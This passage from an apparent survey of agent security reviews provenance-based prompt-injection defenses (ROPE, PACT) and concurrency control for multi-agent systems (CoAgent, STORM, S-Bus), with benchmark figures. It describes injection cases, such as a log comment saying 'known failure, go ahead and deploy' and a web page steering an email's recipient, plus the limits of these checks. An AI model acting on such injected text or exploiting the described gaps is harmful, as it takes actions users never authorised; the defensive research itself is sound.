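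ROPE wouldn't reliably stop the comment "known failure, go ahead and deploy" in run B's log from triggering a deployment. The comment supplies no new value, because the user's request already names what to deploy. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can still trigger an unwanted action using values that ROPE accepts. A harness that checks the origins of values therefore also needs a separate check that the condition for the action holds, such as the deployment rule above.

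### PACT: origins that accumulate

ROPE looks for a value in the original sources and ignores how the agent produced it, so it can refuse a value that the agent correctly calculated from trusted data. PACT, which Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, introduce, instead carries origins forward from step to step. Leaving out unresolved conditions, its rule for combining two values is:

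$$\text{merge}\big((O_1,\tau_1),(O_2,\tau_2)\big) = \big(O_1 \cup O_2,\ \min(\tau_1,\tau_2)\big)$$

$O$ is the set of sources that contributed to a value, and $\tau$ is its trust level. Combining values never removes a source or raises the trust level.

On its own, this rule would soon make almost everything untrusted. PACT remains usable because it sets a different requirement for each input to a tool. If a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss, the page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient.

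In a small controlled test, removing the memory of earlier steps cut security from 100% to 80% without affecting useful work. Without that memory, untrusted text could lose its label when it passed through an intermediate tool, much as a test log can when a harness turns it into a notification.

The AgentDojo results are limited evidence of PACT's security benefit, because the benchmark has only 27 attack tasks and the three models that Fan and colleagues call the strongest resisted 24 to 26 of them with no defense. With PACT, these models blocked every attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks, 38.1–46.4% compared with 46.4–59.8% undefended. They still completed 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL, an earlier defense with the same security score. For two weaker models, security is 100% in the paper's table but 96.3% in its text, a difference of one attack.

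PACT also has to infer much of the history it relies on. On 20 real tools, it identified a value's origin correctly 77.4% of the time. By contrast, a harness can label a background job's output with certainty because it started the job. It can also identify every message that goes into a summary. It has to infer the origin only when the model has mixed sources while writing.

### Why locks and retries suit agents badly

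Origin labels don't stop two agents from changing the same thing at once. Databases usually handle that with locks or optimistic retries. With locks, a program reserves whatever it reads or writes until it finishes. With optimistic retries, it reserves nothing, checks at the end whether anything it read has changed, and starts again if so. Both methods are designed for work that takes milliseconds and is easy to repeat. An agent may hold a lock for minutes, or discard minutes of paid model output when it has to retry. Agents also tend to read widely, which makes conflicts more likely.

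*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a server cluster. Agent A must repair every service that runs a faulty software image, and Agent B must create a trial copy of one of those services. A lists the services before the copy exists, and B reads the faulty image before A repairs the service. Both agents report success, but the new copy runs the faulty image.

The CoAgent system sets an order for the agents at the start and then lets them all work at once. If agent A comes before agent B in that order and changes something B has read, CoAgent notifies B, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. If two changes to the same thing happen in the wrong order, CoAgent can undo and reapply them, because each tool comes with a way to reverse its effect. CoAgent holds back irreversible actions, such as payments, until every earlier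 agent has finished.

| Method | Time in the example | Outcome | Average speed in ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 seconds | Correct | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | Wrong | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Correct | 1.04 |
| Optimistic retries | 63.7 seconds | Correct | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Correct | 1.4 |

Agents without coordination got 13% of the trials right. CoAgent came within about 5% of the accuracy of running one agent at a time. In five of 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues built the ten tests by hand so that two agents would conflict, so the figures describe heavy contention rather than typical use. CoAgent also treats each tool call as happening at a single moment, which doesn't fit a test run that loads files over several minutes.

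Simpler options include file versioning and locks. STORM, the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), keeps a version number for each file and rejects edits based on an old version. It returns the current file, the differences and a list of other outdated files, so the agent can adjust its plan without rereading everything. It then briefly reserves the file so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's edits. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* still recommends locks when a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to work together. That is reasonable if the harness gets the lock before calling the model, but the version tested in that paper didn't.

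### What S-Bus guarantees

These methods require a record of what each agent has read. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a server between the agents and their shared notes keeps this record by logging the version of every note it sends to each agent. Suppose one agent reads that a project uses PostgreSQL and starts writing code for it, while another agent switches the project to SQLite. When the first agent tries to save its code, S-Bus rejects the save because the note has changed.

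The guarantee covers only reads that pass through the server. In the main experiment, 26.1% of the notes that agents relied on in a single step came from these reads. The rest came from the conversation history, which is also where a late test result ends up. Keeping the log for a whole session helps, but Khan estimates that the log still covers less than 70% of real reads.

Within that limit, the guarantee held in a stress test of S-Bus and two ordinary databases. None let a conflicting write through in 472,750 attempts. They rejected about 90% of the attempts, which would waste a lot of work if each attempt had taken a model several minutes. S-Bus is therefore no safer than a good database, but agents can use it without declaring what they read.

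S-Bus also can't detect when two accepted texts contradict each other. When several agents wrote to the same note, the result contradicted itself in every trial with S-Bus's checks on and in 85.6% with them off. Without the checks, agents overwrote one another's work, which removed some of the contradictions. Khan recommends S-Bus only when each agent has its own note to write.

### Are most multi-agent failures concurrency faults?

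Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on poor communication between agents are concurrency faults, and that developers should prioritize concurrency control. Their best evidence is the CAID result, in which agents did better with separate copies of the files.

Their other evidence is weaker. They cite a benchmark in which 37.2% of failures came from agents submitting too early and 29.9% from agents failing to agree. They attribute the early submissions to missing synchronization and the disagreements to conflicting state, but this is their own interpretation. An agent can also submit early because it is careless, as agents working alone did in AsyncTool. In another system, removing a graph of task dependencies cut the success rate from 22% to 10%, but the graph may also have helped the agents plan. A third system finished in 800 seconds with parallel work and 4,505 seconds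 without it, but this comparison doesn't measure how often parallel work goes wrong.

Yang and colleagues concede that current benchmarks can't separate concurrency faults from a lack of ability, but two experiments come closer. CoAgent's tests show that timing alone can make most runs fail when tasks conflict. In Async-RBench, however, most runs failed even when all the reports arrived together. Concurrency faults are real and worth preventing, but nobody has shown that they cause most failures in ordinary multi-agent work.

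### What the checks cost

The checks take negligible time. A version check took a median of 0.10 milliseconds in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, and 99% of PACT's checks took less than 0.3 milliseconds. Waiting and repeated work add far more overhead. In CoAgent's tests, optimistic retries used 83% more tokens than running one agent at a time, while CoAgent used 15% more.

Blocking legitimate work is the bigger problem. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, a version check blocked 80% of harmless changes, because any update to an item raised its version. Checking only the conditions that made the action safe blocked none of them, but it missed all five dangers that the conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval. The version check caught three of the five and missed the two that involved a change stored elsewhere. The study fixed the mix of harmless and harmful changes in advance, so 80%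 isn't an estimate for real use. A sensible compromise is to check conditions for actions that the agent can undo, and also require an unchanged version for those it can't.

Many tools don't report a version. For files, the harness can compute a fingerprint of the contents before the job starts. Some web services return an ETag, a short code that changes with the content, and will update the content only if the code still matches. For other tools, the harness can read the data again just before acting, though the data could still change in the short time between the read and the action. If the harness can't reread the data, it should record the version as unknown and ask the user before doing anything irreversible.

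### Won't better models make this unnecessary?

The best evidence for this objection is Claude Opus 5, which almost never acted on a result from the wrong task in ReplayBench. But newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released two months later, failed nearly every time. Error rates across the eight models ran from 1.9% to 96.7%, so a developer who relies on the model for protection could lose it by switching to a cheaper one. Zhi and colleagues didn't test the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

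A better model also can't use information it never receives, such as the revoked approvals that nearly every model in ReplayBench failed on. Lyu and colleagues write that "no stronger model would act differently" from the two agents on the server cluster, each of which acted sensibly on what it had read.

Better models help with the parts of these systems that need judgment. When Ma and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with cheaper models for choosing ROPE's rules, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 36.7% to 20.0–23.3%, and attacks succeeded up to 5.8% of the time. Preventing the cheaper models from loosening any default rule brought successful attacks back to zero, but the agent completed only 15.0–18.3% of its tasks.
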